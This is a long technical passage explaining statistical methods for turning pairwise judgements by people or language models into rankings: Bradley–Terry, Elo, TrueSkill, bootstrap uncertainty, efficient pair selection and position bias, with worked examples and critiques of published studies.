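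P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ)), P(tie) = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

The program estimates the strengths and ν, the odds of a tie between two equal items. If ν is 0.5, equal items tie a third of the time. Items with strengths of 4 and 1 tie 29% of the time, and the stronger one wins 57%. Counting those ties as half-wins gives the stronger item 71% of the points, which corresponds to a strength ratio of 2.5 in the plain model instead of 4. Half-wins therefore make differences in strength look smaller when ties are common, but they usually have little effect on the order. Zhao and colleagues ranked their Chinese paintings without anchors, first using Elo with half-wins and then Davidson's model, and the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.999.

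Unbeaten images are a bigger problem. If an image has won every comparison, raising its strength always improves the fit, so its best-fitting strength is infinite. Likewise, if Seoul streets won every comparison with Boston streets, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two cities' strengths grows. If no Seoul street was compared with a Boston street, the data don't show which city ranks higher. The fit is finite and unique only if, however the images are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This condition is harder to meet with language models, because a nearly deterministic judge may produce a 15–0 result where people would split 12–3.

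Researchers sometimes drop the images that cause this problem, as Newman did with a small number of the face photographs. This is harmless when testing an algorithm but unsuitable for producing a ranking, since the unbeaten images may well be the best ones. The alternative is regularisation, which adds a mild prior assumption that keeps the strengths finite. Newman's version is equivalent to giving every image one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average image. An image that won all three of its comparisons with average opponents then gets a strength of 4, and one that won all ten gets 11. In the three-image example, the prior shrinks the gaps only from 120 to 114 points.

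Regularisation also produces a combined ranking when two groups have never been compared with each other, and this can mislead. With Newman's prior, the program would give Seoul and Boston the same average score and interleave their streets. The judge's choices would determine the order within each city, but the prior alone would determine how the cities compare.

### Elo ratings and the order of results

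A joint fit uses all the results at once. The Elo system instead goes through them one at a time and adjusts two ratings after each. If images A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A's rating then changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a K of 32, if two images are both rated 1500, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. An unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

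The final ratings depend on the order of the results, because each adjustment depends on the ratings at that moment. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and A wins 10 of 15 comparisons. A finishes 6 points ahead if its ten wins come first, and 166 points ahead if its five losses come first. The joint fit puts A 120 points ahead in both cases. In chess it makes sense for recent games to count more, because players improve and decline, but a photograph doesn't change, so the order of the comparisons shouldn't affect its score.

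Running through the results many times in random order, with a shrinking K, reduces the problem and brings the ratings close to the joint fit. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the pairs and cut K by 0.5% after each of their 150 passes. Even so, when they reran Elo on the same experts' comparisons, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.991 with the old one, while a joint fit would have given exactly 1. Aczel and colleagues note that Elo-style updates are not guaranteed to converge to the best fit, whereas Zermelo's method is for the basic model. If all the comparisons have already been collected, there is little reason to use Elo instead of a joint fit.

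### How uncertain the scores are

A list of scores can look much more precise than the data allow. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how uncertain the scores are. In the three-image example, a program draws 45 results at random from the original 45, putting each one back after drawing it, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the model to this new set, then repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The bootstrap interval for a score is the range that contains the middle 95% of its fitted values.

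The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of −36 to 277 Elo points for A's lead over B, and a bootstrap should give a similar result. The best estimate is about 120, but the interval includes zero, so these 45 judgements don't establish that A is better than B. They do separate A from C, with an interval of about 72 to 410. With ten times as many judgements in the same proportions, the interval for A's lead over B would narrow to between 71 and 170.

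Two images are best compared by calculating an interval for the difference between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one image is clearly ahead. An image will be unbeaten in some resamples, so the fit needs regularisation. Recording each image's position in every resample can show, for example, that an image was in the top ten in 80% of them.

The interval is also less reliable if the results aren't independent. A language model that answers the same question 15 times may repeat one judgement 15 times, and resampling the individual answers would then make the ranking look far more certain than it is. In that case, the program should resample whole pairs, or whole prompt wordings if the ranking should hold for other wordings too. No kind of resampling reveals an error that the model makes consistently.

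When several judges contribute, some may be more careful than others. The method by Aczel and colleagues estimates a quality q for each judge and sets the chance that the judge picks i over j at

q × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) + (1 − q) × 1/2.

Under this formula, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and picks at random otherwise. This also suits position bias if the program places the images at random, because a judge that always picks the left image then produces the same win counts as one that guesses. The formula doesn't help with judges that share a mistaken preference, since they would agree with each other and all receive high values of q.

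### Asking fewer questions

Comparing every pair of n images takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 499,500 for 1,000 images. For the 110,988 street images in Place Pulse 2.0, it would take about 6.2 billion.

The judge can skip many pairs, provided that the remaining ones still connect all the images. When Zhao and colleagues kept half of a model's comparisons of 50 paintings, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the full one. Choosing pairs at random is easy to set up, but a program can skip more pairs by choosing those whose results are still uncertain, for example by using TrueSkill's σ.

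Sorting needs far fewer comparisons than testing every pair. Merge sort, for instance, combines short sorted lists two at a time, repeatedly comparing the best remaining image in each list and moving the winner to the combined list. The number of comparisons grows roughly as n × log₂ n, which is 664 for 100 images, while testing every pair takes 4,950. But sorting treats every answer as final, so one mistake can leave an image far from its proper place. It also leaves out any comparison that could contradict the order so far, so the top image is always unbeaten and the Bradley–Terry model has no finite fit. Sorting alone therefore gives an order, but no distances between images and no measure of uncertainty.

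*Dodgersort* (Park, Chung and Jang, 2026) combines merge sort with models that decide the easy comparisons. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, first places the images in rough groups, such as "infant", "teenager" and "adult" for a ranking by age. Merge sort then determines which pairs to compare. An ensemble that includes Elo, Bradley–Terry and a small neural network decides the pairs it is confident about. A person decides the rest, and the ensemble learns from those decisions. The table shows the average number of human comparisons across sets of retina scans, historical photographs and photographs ranked by beauty. EZ-Sort is an earlier method that also uses CLIP.

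| Images | Every pair | Plain sorting | EZ-Sort | Dodgersort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 126 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 240 | 144 | 147 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 582 | 475 | 400 |

Dodgersort needed 11% fewer comparisons than EZ-Sort with 30 images and 16% fewer with 100, but slightly more with 50. Park and colleagues validated the method with people only on sets of 30, so the 16% reduction is less certain. In a simulated test on 100 faces of known age, Dodgersort used 72 more comparisons than EZ-Sort but put about 92% of pairs in the right order, compared with 84% for EZ-Sort.

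The five annotators' rankings also agreed with each other at least as well when they used Dodgersort as when they used EZ-Sort, on most measures. This is weak evidence of quality because the software answers 30% to 40% of the questions itself and starts every annotator from the same rough order. Both would make the rankings more alike even if the automatic answers were wrong.

For thousands of images, using a fixed reference pool takes even fewer calls. PSDISTILL, the method Zhao and colleagues used to train a model on its own comparisons, scored about 3,000 unlabelled paintings this way. It picked 50 at random, compared every pair among them, calculated their Elo ratings and froze those ratings. It then compared each of the other 2,950 paintings with ten random members of the pool and estimated that painting's rating from the results. This took 1,225 + 2,950 × 10 = 30,725 calls to the model,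 about 146 times fewer than the 4,498,500 needed to compare every pair. Each call covered all five aesthetic qualities. Adding another painting later takes only ten more calls.

Ten comparisons are too few to place a painting precisely. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a painting that is worse than five of the fifty in the pool has a 31% chance of meeting none of those five and winning all ten comparisons, as the best painting in the collection would. Any error in the pool's frozen ratings also affects the score of every painting compared against the pool. This imprecision is acceptable in PSDISTILL because the scores are used as training data, where errors partly average out over thousands of paintings. Finding the best painting would require a second round of comparisons among the leaders.

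### Letting the language model merge the results

A language model can also produce the ranking from a list of pair results. Liu, Song and Chen (2026) tried this in *Pairwise Comparison-Based Salient Object Ranking Using Multimodal Large Models* to rank the objects within a photograph by how strongly each attracts attention. They showed GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, two objects at a time on a reconstructed background and asked which stood out more, with "Equal" as an option. They then gave the same model the results as a list of statements such as "Object1 > Object2" and asked for the most likely overall order.

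They compared this with a Bradley–Terry fit to the same results, using what they describe as 200 photographs with three to eight objects each. They scored each ranking against data on where people look. On a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's merged rankings scored 0.822 and the Bradley–Terry rankings scored 0.805. On a stricter measure that also penalises errors in outlining the objects, the merged rankings scored 0.609 and the Bradley–Terry rankings scored 0.592.

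These differences are small, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them. The scores being compared may also come from different sets of photographs, because GPT-5.2's two scores are identical to those the paper reports for the full test set of 2,929 photographs. Liu and colleagues ran Bradley–Terry with a software library's default parameters and don't mention regularisation, although unbeaten objects must be common in photographs with so few objects.

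They suggest that GPT-5.2 did better because it could use common sense, such as knowing that a person usually attracts more attention than a sheep. That would require the list to name the objects, but their example uses labels like "Object1". If the list did include names, the model was adding its own judgement to the comparisons it was supposed to combine. This might improve the ranking, but the ranking would no longer be based only on the pair results.

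Liu and colleagues report that 96% of GPT-5.2's rankings were "cycle-free", against 82% of Bradley–Terry's. They call a ranking cycle-free if it contradicts none of the pair results that were "originally consistent", but they don't explain how they decided which results were consistent. In the usual sense, a cycle means that A is above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible in a single ordered list, so every ranking from either method would be cycle-free.

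The most natural reading is that a result is consistent if it isn't part of a cycle. Under that reading, Bradley–Terry can never contradict a consistent result if every pair has a clear winner. Suppose X beat Y and this result is in no cycle. X must also have beaten every object that Y beat, because if Y beat Z and Z beat X, the three results would form a cycle. X therefore has at least one more win than Y. When every pair meets once, Bradley–Terry ranks objects by their number of wins, so it puts X above Y. The failures in 18% of rankings must therefore come from ties, missing answers, the way the software ran the fit, or a different definition of consistency, and are not evidence that Bradley–Terry handles cycles badly.

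The study's count of those cycles is also unreliable. It lists 1,183 groups of three from photographs with three objects, but each such photograph contains only one group of three, so the sample of 200 photographs could have produced at most 200. A note under the table calls the counts approximate and illustrative.

A clearer test would count how many pair results each ranking contradicts. The order that contradicts the fewest is called the Kemeny ranking, and *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses an approximation of it to combine a model's preferences. Finding the exact Kemeny ranking becomes very slow for large sets, but eight objects have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check in well under a second. Comparing both methods' counts with the minimum would show how closely each method follows the pair results, separately from how well its ranking matches where people look.

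## How TrueSkill gives scores with uncertainty

TrueSkill is a rating system that keeps an estimated score for each item and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It updates both after each comparison. The uncertainty is available from the start, without the repeated refitting that a bootstrap needs, so a program can use it between comparisons, for example to choose which images to compare next.

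Microsoft built TrueSkill to find evenly matched opponents for players on Xbox Live, its online gaming service. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) also covers teams and games with more than two players, but ranking images usually needs only the two-player version, with each image as a player and each comparison as a match.

### The model and its settings

In TrueSkill, each image has a latent score. Its performance in any one comparison varies around that score, following a normal distribution with standard deviation β, and the image with the higher performance wins. This is Thurstone's Case V, and the Bradley–Terry model is its logistic counterpart. TrueSkill adds a normal distribution over each latent score, with mean μ as the estimate and standard deviation σ as the uncertainty. Every image starts with the same wide distribution, and each result shifts and narrows the distributions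 for the two images compared.

| Setting | What it controls | Usual value | Value for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting μ | Score before any comparisons | 25 | 25 |
| Starting σ | Uncertainty before any comparisons | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 | 8.33 |
| β | Noise in a single performance | 25/6 ≈ 4.17 | 4.17 |
| τ | Drift in the latent score between matches | 25/300 ≈ 0.083 | 0 |
| Draw probability | How often even matches end in a tie | 10% | 0 for a forced choice |

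Herbrich and colleagues report the first four usual values for Xbox Live. The 10% is a common software default and doesn't come from their paper.

The number 25 is arbitrary, because doubling μ, σ, β and τ together would leave the order and all the predictions unchanged. The ratio of the starting σ to β does affect the predictions. At the usual ratio of two to one, TrueSkill predicts that the better of two randomly chosen images will win about 85% of the time. If the images are much more evenly matched than that, the starting σ is too wide, and a few early results will spread the scores too far apart. β also gives score differences a meaning, because an image whose latent score is one β higher than another's should win 76% of their comparisons.

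Drift allows for players who improve or get worse. Before each match, the program adds τ² to the player's σ², so that old results gradually count for less. A photograph doesn't change, so τ should be zero. With the usual τ, σ can't fall below about 0.8, however many times an image is compared with evenly matched ones. Drift makes little difference after twenty comparisons per image but matters after several hundred.

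The draw probability sets a draw margin, ε. An image wins only if its performance is more than ε higher, and smaller differences are ties. For two evenly matched images,

draw probability = 2Φ(ε / (√2 β)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is again the share of the standard bell curve below x. A draw probability of 10% gives an ε of 0.74. If the judge has to pick a winner, ε should be zero, since otherwise the program counts each win as slightly stronger evidence than it is. If the judge can declare ties, the margin should reflect how often it does so. Herbrich and colleagues set it from the share of draws in their data. A draw probability of 40%, close to Qwen3-VL-8B's tie rate in *GenArena*, corresponds to an ε of 3.1, about four times the default.

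### Updating after one comparison

With no ties and no drift, the update after a comparison starts from four quantities:

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

t = (μ_winner − μ_loser) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t)

w = v(v + t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. Φ(t) is the probability that the model gave to this result beforehand, so v is large when the result is a surprise. The winner's μ then rises by v × σ_winner²/c, and the loser's falls by v × σ_loser²/c. For each image, the new variance is

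new σ² = σ² × (1 − w × σ²/c²).

These formulas are approximate. Knowing which performance was higher rules out some of the possible differences between the two, which leaves a bell curve with one side cut off. TrueSkill replaces this shape with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which v and w are used to calculate.

For two new images, c² is 2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44 = 173.6, so c is 13.18. Their means are equal, so t is 0, v is 0.798 and w is 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 0.798 × 69.44/13.18 = 4.21 to 29.21, and the loser's falls by the same amount to 20.79. Both variances fall from 69.44 to 51.76, so each σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

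The predicted chance that the same image would win again is Φ(8.41/11.76), or 76%. If the 8.41-point lead were certain, the prediction would be 92%. The difference comes from σ, which accounts for the possibility that the lead after a single comparison is mostly luck.

The table compares this match with two matches between settled images, which both have a σ of 2.

| Comparison | Chance of this result | Winner's μ | Loser's μ | Both σs |
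|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two new images | 50% | 25 → 29.21 | 25 → 20.79 | 8.33 → 7.19 |
| Settled images, favourite wins | 82% | 30 → 30.20 | 24 → 23.80 | 2 → 1.96 |
| Settled images, upset | 18% | 24 → 24.89 | 30 → 29.11 | 2 → 1.92 |

The upset moves the scores more than four times as far as the expected win, but it is less than a quarter as likely. If the model's probabilities are right, the movements cancel out on average.

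σ falls even after the upset, because w always lies between 0 and 1. Contradictory results therefore never make TrueSkill less certain. An image that keeps beating strong opponents and losing to weak ones can end up with as small a σ as one with a perfectly orderly record. σ mainly reflects how many comparisons an image has had and how evenly matched they were, and it leaves out any error that the judge makes consistently.

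TrueSkill can change the two images' scores by different amounts, whereas Elo would change both equally. For example, if a new image beats a settled one with a σ of 2 and both have a μ of 25, the new image gains 5.3 points and the settled one loses 0.3.

A tie pulls the two images' means together. With the usual settings, a tie between two new images leaves both means at 25 and lowers each σ to 6.46, more than a win does. These settings treat ties as rare, so a tie is strong evidence that two images are close. If a judge often declares ties and the tie rate is still set to 10%, σ falls too quickly.

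Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on results from the test release of the video game Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner slightly less often than Elo (32.4% against 33.2%). The researchers then tested each system on the fifth of games that the other rated most evenly matched. TrueSkill was wrong in 30.8% of its games and Elo in 40.6%. In games between small teams, Elo did slightly better on the full set. For ranking images, the main reason to prefer TrueSkill to Elo is therefore that it provides σ, since its order is at most slightly more accurate.

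### How quickly σ falls

The update formula determines how σ falls with the number of comparisons. The table assumes that every opponent is evenly matched and has had the same number of comparisons. The third column shows how far apart two images' means must be for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. The last column shows how often the better image would win with that lead.

| Comparisons per image | σ | Lead needed | Win rate at that lead |
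|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 15.4 | over 99% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 92% |
| 22 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 81% |
| 29 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 64% |

With about three comparisons per image, as in Place Pulse 2.0, TrueSkill can separate two street images only if people would almost always choose the same one. Even after 22 comparisons, it can't reliably order two images if the better one would win 70% of the time. Random pairing makes this worse because many pairs are unevenly matched, and their results add little information.

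### Rankings of several images

A judge can also rank several images at once. TrueSkill treats such a ranking as a chain of comparisons between neighbours. If the judge ranks A above B and B above C, TrueSkill treats A's performance as higher than B's, and B's as higher than C's. A separate comparison between A and C is unnecessary because its result follows from the other two.

B has a single performance that appears in both comparisons, so the program has to solve them together, passing information back and forth along the chain until the numbers stop changing. Starting from three new images, this gives A, B and C scores of about 31.31, 25.00 and 18.69. If the program instead treated A–B and B–C as separate matches and updated once for each, the scores would be 29.21, 25.04 and 19.31. A's score would be lower because it would not take into account B's win over C.

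Another shortcut is to split the ranking into all its pairs and enter each pair as an independent match. This makes σ too small, because TrueSkill assumes a new performance by both images in every match, but the judge gave the whole ranking in one answer. The effect is slight with three images. A and C both have a σ of 6.71 after the joint update, compared with 6.60 and 6.38 respectively after three separate matches, and B's σ barely differs.

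The effect grows with the length of the list. Even an endless ranking could reveal no more than how each image performed on that one occasion, and a single performance still contains noise of size β. One ranking therefore can't reduce σ from 8.33 to below

σ₀β / √(σ₀² + β²) = 3.73,

where σ₀ is the starting σ. Splitting the ranking removes this limit. In a list of 50 images, each image would appear in 49 matches, as if the judge had looked at it afresh 49 times, and σ would keep falling as the list got longer. A language model's ranking of ten images is likewise one answer, even though it contains 45 pairs.

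Herbrich and colleagues acknowledge a smaller problem with ties in a ranking. If A ties with B and B ties with C, the chain only requires each neighbouring pair to be within ε, so A and C can differ by up to 2ε and still count as tied.

### The cautious score

Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, a cautious score that the player's true skill very probably exceeds. New players start at 25 − 3 × 8.33 = 0, and their score rises as they win and as σ falls. After the first match in the example above, the winner has a cautious score of 7.6 and the loser −0.8. About 0.1% of a normal distribution lies below μ − 3σ. Herbrich and colleagues describe this point as the 1% lower quantile, but that would be μ − 2.33σ.

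This score keeps players off the top of the leaderboard until they have played well in many games. It can also keep images off a shortlist until they have done well in many comparisons. Suppose one photograph has a μ of 35 and a σ of 4, and another has a μ of 32 and a σ of 2. The first has the higher estimate, but its cautious score (μ − 3σ) is 23 and the other's is 26. The second is the better choice for someone who needs one photograph that is almost certainly good.

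For a full ranking, μ is a better score than μ − 3σ. Sorting by μ − 3σ pushes down images that have had few comparisons, so the bottom of the list mixes them with poor images. A city that used it to find its least attractive streets might send planners to streets with too little data. Sorting by μ + 3σ, lowest first, finds images that are almost certainly poor. If all the images have had similar numbers of comparisons against similar opponents, their σs are nearly equal and all three scores give almost the same order.

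### Why the order of updates matters

The order of results affects TrueSkill's scores because the program approximates the probability distribution over scores after every comparison and never returns to earlier results. Without drift, exact calculations under the model would give the same scores in any order. If A beats B, then B beats C, then A beats C, A's final score is 30.74. If B beats C first, then A beats B, then A beats C, A's final score is 32.11, because B's win over C has already raised B's score when A beats B.

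Order can have a much larger effect when the same pair is compared repeatedly. In the earlier Elo example, A wins 10 of 15 comparisons with B. If A's ten wins come first, TrueSkill places A 6.0 points behind B. If A's five losses come first, A finishes 11.0 points ahead. Fitting the same model to all 15 comparisons at once puts A about 2.5 points ahead in both cases.

This happens because TrueSkill stores a separate σ for each image. Ten comparisons between A and B give a lot of information about the gap between their scores, but none about whether both are high or low on the overall scale. Separate σs can't record that the gap is known more precisely than the scores themselves, so the program treats the gap as less certain than it is, and the late results move it too far. The error is rarely this large when the results are entered in random order, and it shrinks when each image is compared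 with many others. But studies with language models often ask about the same pair ten times or more, and a program that enters each pair's answers as a block risks this error.

The usual remedy is to shuffle the comparisons, run TrueSkill several times and average the results. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) did this for text in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, to find out how much certainty radiologists convey with phrases such as "likely" or "cannot be excluded". Four language models each compared all 861 pairs of 42 phrases ten times, with different example sentences each time, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. The researchers ran TrueSkill on these in ten random orders and averaged the μs and σs.

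The ranking was very stable. With only five comparisons per pair from each model, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the original, and the average phrase moved by less than one place. This is unsurprising, since each phrase still took part in 820 comparisons, down from 1,640 in the full run. Processing the same model's answers in a different order changed the ranking only slightly, and less than switching to a different model did.

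Averaging the σs doesn't capture either kind of variation. If an image's μ is 28 in one order and 31 in another, the average σ doesn't include that three-point spread, so the spread is worth reporting too. As with Elo, a joint fit avoids the problem. Herbrich and colleagues planned a similar analysis for chess that would process historical games together instead of one after another.

The radiology study also needed to convert its scores into probabilities, because the phrases' μs, which ran from 7.07 to 43.44, don't measure how likely a finding is. Two radiologists estimated the probabilities conveyed by the lowest- and highest-scoring phrases, which came to 0.17 and 0.84. Rabaey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve through those two points and used it to convert the other μs. The probabilities therefore depend on two people's judgements of two phrases, as well as on the thousands of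 model answers that determined the order.

### How many comparisons are enough

The most cited estimate of how many comparisons a street image needs when people are judging is 22, from *Designing Effective Image-based Surveys for Urban Visual Perception* (Gu, Quintana and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 309 university students judged 90 street images from Lima, Amsterdam and Athens on the six Place Pulse questions. Each image received about 92 pairwise judgements on average, far more than usual, so that the team could test how many were needed. Like Salesses and colleagues, they correlated the scores from separate sets of judgements, repeating the split 200 times for each set size. They recommended at least 22 judgements per image for pairwise comparisons, compared with 12 for ratings on a five-point scale.

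It is less clear that the 22 applies to TrueSkill. Gu and colleagues also calculated Q scores, a simpler method that Salesses and colleagues introduced with the first Place Pulse. If W is an image's share of wins and L its share of losses,

Q = (10/3) × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images it lost to + 1).

*Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), which shares several authors with the survey study, cites that study for minimums of 22 comparisons for Q scores and 29 for TrueSkill. But Beneduce and colleagues cite it for a TrueSkill minimum of 22. They applied that minimum to the safety scores in Place Pulse 2.0, which left only 1,530 images.

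The higher figure for TrueSkill fits another result from the survey. Gu and colleagues scored the same places from three types of image, such as panoramas and ordinary views, and the TrueSkill scores agreed less across image types than the Q scores did. They suggest that TrueSkill is more sensitive to the same data. This could be partly because TrueSkill scores, unlike Q scores, depend on the order of the comparisons. The two methods still gave very similar results overall, with correlations above 0.9.

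Dubey and colleagues wrote that TrueSkill needs a similar number, 24 to 36 comparisons per image, although the TrueSkill paper they cite gives no such figure. They calculated that Place Pulse 2.0 would need at least 1.2 million comparisons per question, several times what it had collected after 33 months. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the comparisons from the images. *City landscape in sight* (2026), a study of views from apartment windows, used TrueSkill with about 18 comparisons per image for each of six qualities, which is more than either Place Pulse dataset had but below 22.

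These numbers depend on the images and on who compares them. A correlation across a whole set of images stabilises after fewer comparisons if the images are very different, and it can be high while the order of neighbouring images is still uncertain, as the table of σs shows. The estimates also come from many different people, whose disagreements average out, so they may not hold for one language model that repeats its answers.

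Language models make it affordable to run more comparisons than these minimums. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) collected the local laws of thousands of American cities and counties and scored them on four qualities, including how hard they are to understand and how paternalistic they are. For each quality, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, made 200,000 comparisons among 10,000 ordinances, with ties allowed. Comparing every pair would have taken almost 50 million comparisons.

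This works out to 40 comparisons per ordinance, comfortably above 22. However, the model judged every pair in both orders. If the 200,000 comparisons include both orders, each ordinance had only about 20 different pairings, each judged twice. Judging both orders is good practice, but the second answer partly repeats the first. TrueSkill counts it as new evidence, so σ comes out too small.

Peskoff and colleagues used the TrueSkill means to train a much smaller model that scores an ordinance on its own. On ordinances it hadn't seen, its scores correlated with TrueSkill's at 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the quality being scored. The researchers could then score all 2.2 million passages in the collection without further comparisons. The correlations show that the small model learned to imitate GPT-5.4-nano's judgements, but not that a lawyer would agree with them. The training used only μ, so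 ordinances with uncertain scores counted as much as those with precise ones. Giving more weight to ordinances with a small σ would be an easy improvement.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

A program can use μ and σ to pick the comparisons that will teach it most. Averaged over the two possible results, the expected fall in image 1's variance is

(σ₁⁴ / c²) × φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))].

The second factor is 0.64 when the images are evenly matched, 0.44 when t is 1 and 0.13 when t is 2. The best comparisons are therefore between images with similar means, at least one of which still has a large σ.

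Herbrich and colleagues chose opponents with a related measure, the probability of a draw relative to its highest possible value:

match quality = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2c²)).

They say that a good match is one with an unpredictable outcome, and that such matches are also the most informative. This holds for differences in μ but can fail for differences in σ. Two new images have a match quality of 0.45, while two settled images with equal means and σs of 2 have a match quality of 0.90. But comparing the new images should lower each one's variance by 17.7, while comparing the settled images should lower it by 0.24. A program that always picked the pair with the highest match quality would keep comparing images whose scores are already fairly certain.

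Match quality works much better for placing one new item in an existing ranking, because the new item's σ is the same whichever opponent the program picks, and a settled opponent is more useful. A new image's variance should fall by 28.4 against a settled image with the same mean, compared with 17.7 against another new image. The radiology study used match quality to place 2,066 sentences among its 42 ranked phrases. The program compared each sentence with the phrase most likely to draw with it, updated the score and chose again, using each phrase at most five times. It stopped once the sentence's rank had stayed the same for ten steps, or after 100 steps. Each sentence cost about 4.5 cents on average.

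*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used TrueSkill to choose pairs but not to calculate the final scores. It ranked video clips by emotional qualities, such as how pleasant a feeling a clip evokes. Half of the comparisons paired clips with large σs and similar μs. Another 30% paired a clip with a nearby anchor, which is a clip with a fixed score from 15 human raters. The remaining 20% paired clips at different levels of the scale, because comparing only similar clips can produce groups with few comparisons between them.

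After each comparison, TrueSkill's fast update provided temporary scores for choosing the next pairs. Once enough new results had arrived, the program refitted all the scores together, using a logistic model that allows for ties and estimates how reliable each judge is. This joint fit doesn't depend on the order of the results. The program then continued from the new scores and stopped when the average uncertainty was low enough. With human judges, the method took 35,639 comparisons and cost about 60% as much as conventional ratings.

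The team also tested the method with a committee of five multimodal models as the judge, and compared several versions on only one quality, how pleasant a feeling a clip evokes. When TrueSkill alone chose the pairs and calculated the scores, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74. Refitting the scores jointly without changing how the program chose pairs gave 0.73. Adding the comparisons with anchors lowered this to 0.68, while adding only the links between levels raised it to 0.75. The full method reached 0.76.

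These differences are small, and Gao and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for them. The joint fit may have gained nothing by itself because TrueSkill's choices left too few links between distant parts of the scale. If so, a program that picks pairs by σ should reserve some comparisons for images that are far apart, even though each such comparison looks uninformative on its own.

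## When repeating the question or swapping the images changes the answer

A model asked twice to compare the same two images may choose image A the first time and image B the second. If the two questions were identical, the change is random variation. If the images swapped places between the two questions, the change may also come from position bias, the tendency to favour an image because of where or when it appears. Collecting more answers averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove position bias if the images always appear in the same order.

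### Measuring each kind of change

Repeat agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The flip rate is the share on which it chooses a different image when the images swap places. If the judge must pick a winner, a flip means it chose the same slot both times. Net preference for the first slot is the share of pairs on which it chose the first slot both times, minus the share on which it chose the second slot both times.

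Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of images in both orders. It picks the same image both times in 60 pairs, the first slot twice in 30 and the second slot twice in 10. The flip rate is 40%. The net preference for the first slot is 30 minus 10, or 20 points, which is also how much more often images win when they come first than when they come second.

A high flip rate doesn't prove position bias, because a judge that guessed at random would flip on half of all pairs without favouring either slot. A simple model separates the two causes. Let d be the judge's log-odds for A over B if position had no influence, and let b be the pull towards the first slot. The log-odds of choosing A are then

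d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second.

If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so the judge chooses A with a probability of 82% in the first order and 38% in the second. Without the bias, both would be 62%. A judge that always gives its likelier answer would choose A in one order and B in the other, so the votes would tie. Adding the two log-odds still favours A, because b cancels and the sum is 1, which is twice d.

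If the judge's answers instead vary at random with these probabilities, it flips on 58% of such pairs. Asking the identical question twice would change the answer 38% of the time anyway, so position bias accounts for only the remaining 19 points. This remainder is the square of the gap between the two probabilities (0.44² = 0.19). More generally, if answers are independent,

flip rate − repeat disagreement = average of (p₁ − p₂)²,

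where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of choosing A when it comes first and second. This difference reveals position bias even if the judge favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, which would cancel out in the net preference.

In the Seoul study by Jang and colleagues, the models changed their answers only 7 percentage points more often when the images were swapped than when the same question was repeated, so position bias accounts for about a quarter of the changes after a swap. But those 7 points still imply that an image's chance of winning typically differed by about 26 points between the left and right positions, since √0.07 is about 0.26.

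### How large the bias is

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five judges on 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a dataset that includes a caption for each pair and records which image annotators preferred. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each judge chose the preferred image, using the study's short names for the judges. The last column combines the judge's margins from both orders, as the summed log-odds does.

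| Judge | Preferred image first | Preferred image second | One question, random order | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q8 | 86.6 | 45.1 | 65.8 | 70.1 |
| q32 | 78.6 | 57.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| ivl38 | 86.4 | 43.3 | 64.8 | 70.5 |
| mst24 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| ur7 | 68.4 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 64.5 |

All five judges favoured the first image, by 7 to 43 points. Three of them chose the worse image more than half the time when it came first. If all the pairs were equally difficult, q8's results would correspond to d = 0.83 and b = 1.03, so the worked example's b = 1 is realistic.

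*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller bias in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, used between April and June 2025. The model compared edited images from GenAI-Bench, first with the better image always on the left and then always on the right. Its accuracy was 55.3% with the better image on the left and 50.2% with it on the right, a gap of 5.1 points for which the paper gives no uncertainty interval. Both scores are well above chance, because the test has more than two possible answers and guessing would score about 26%.

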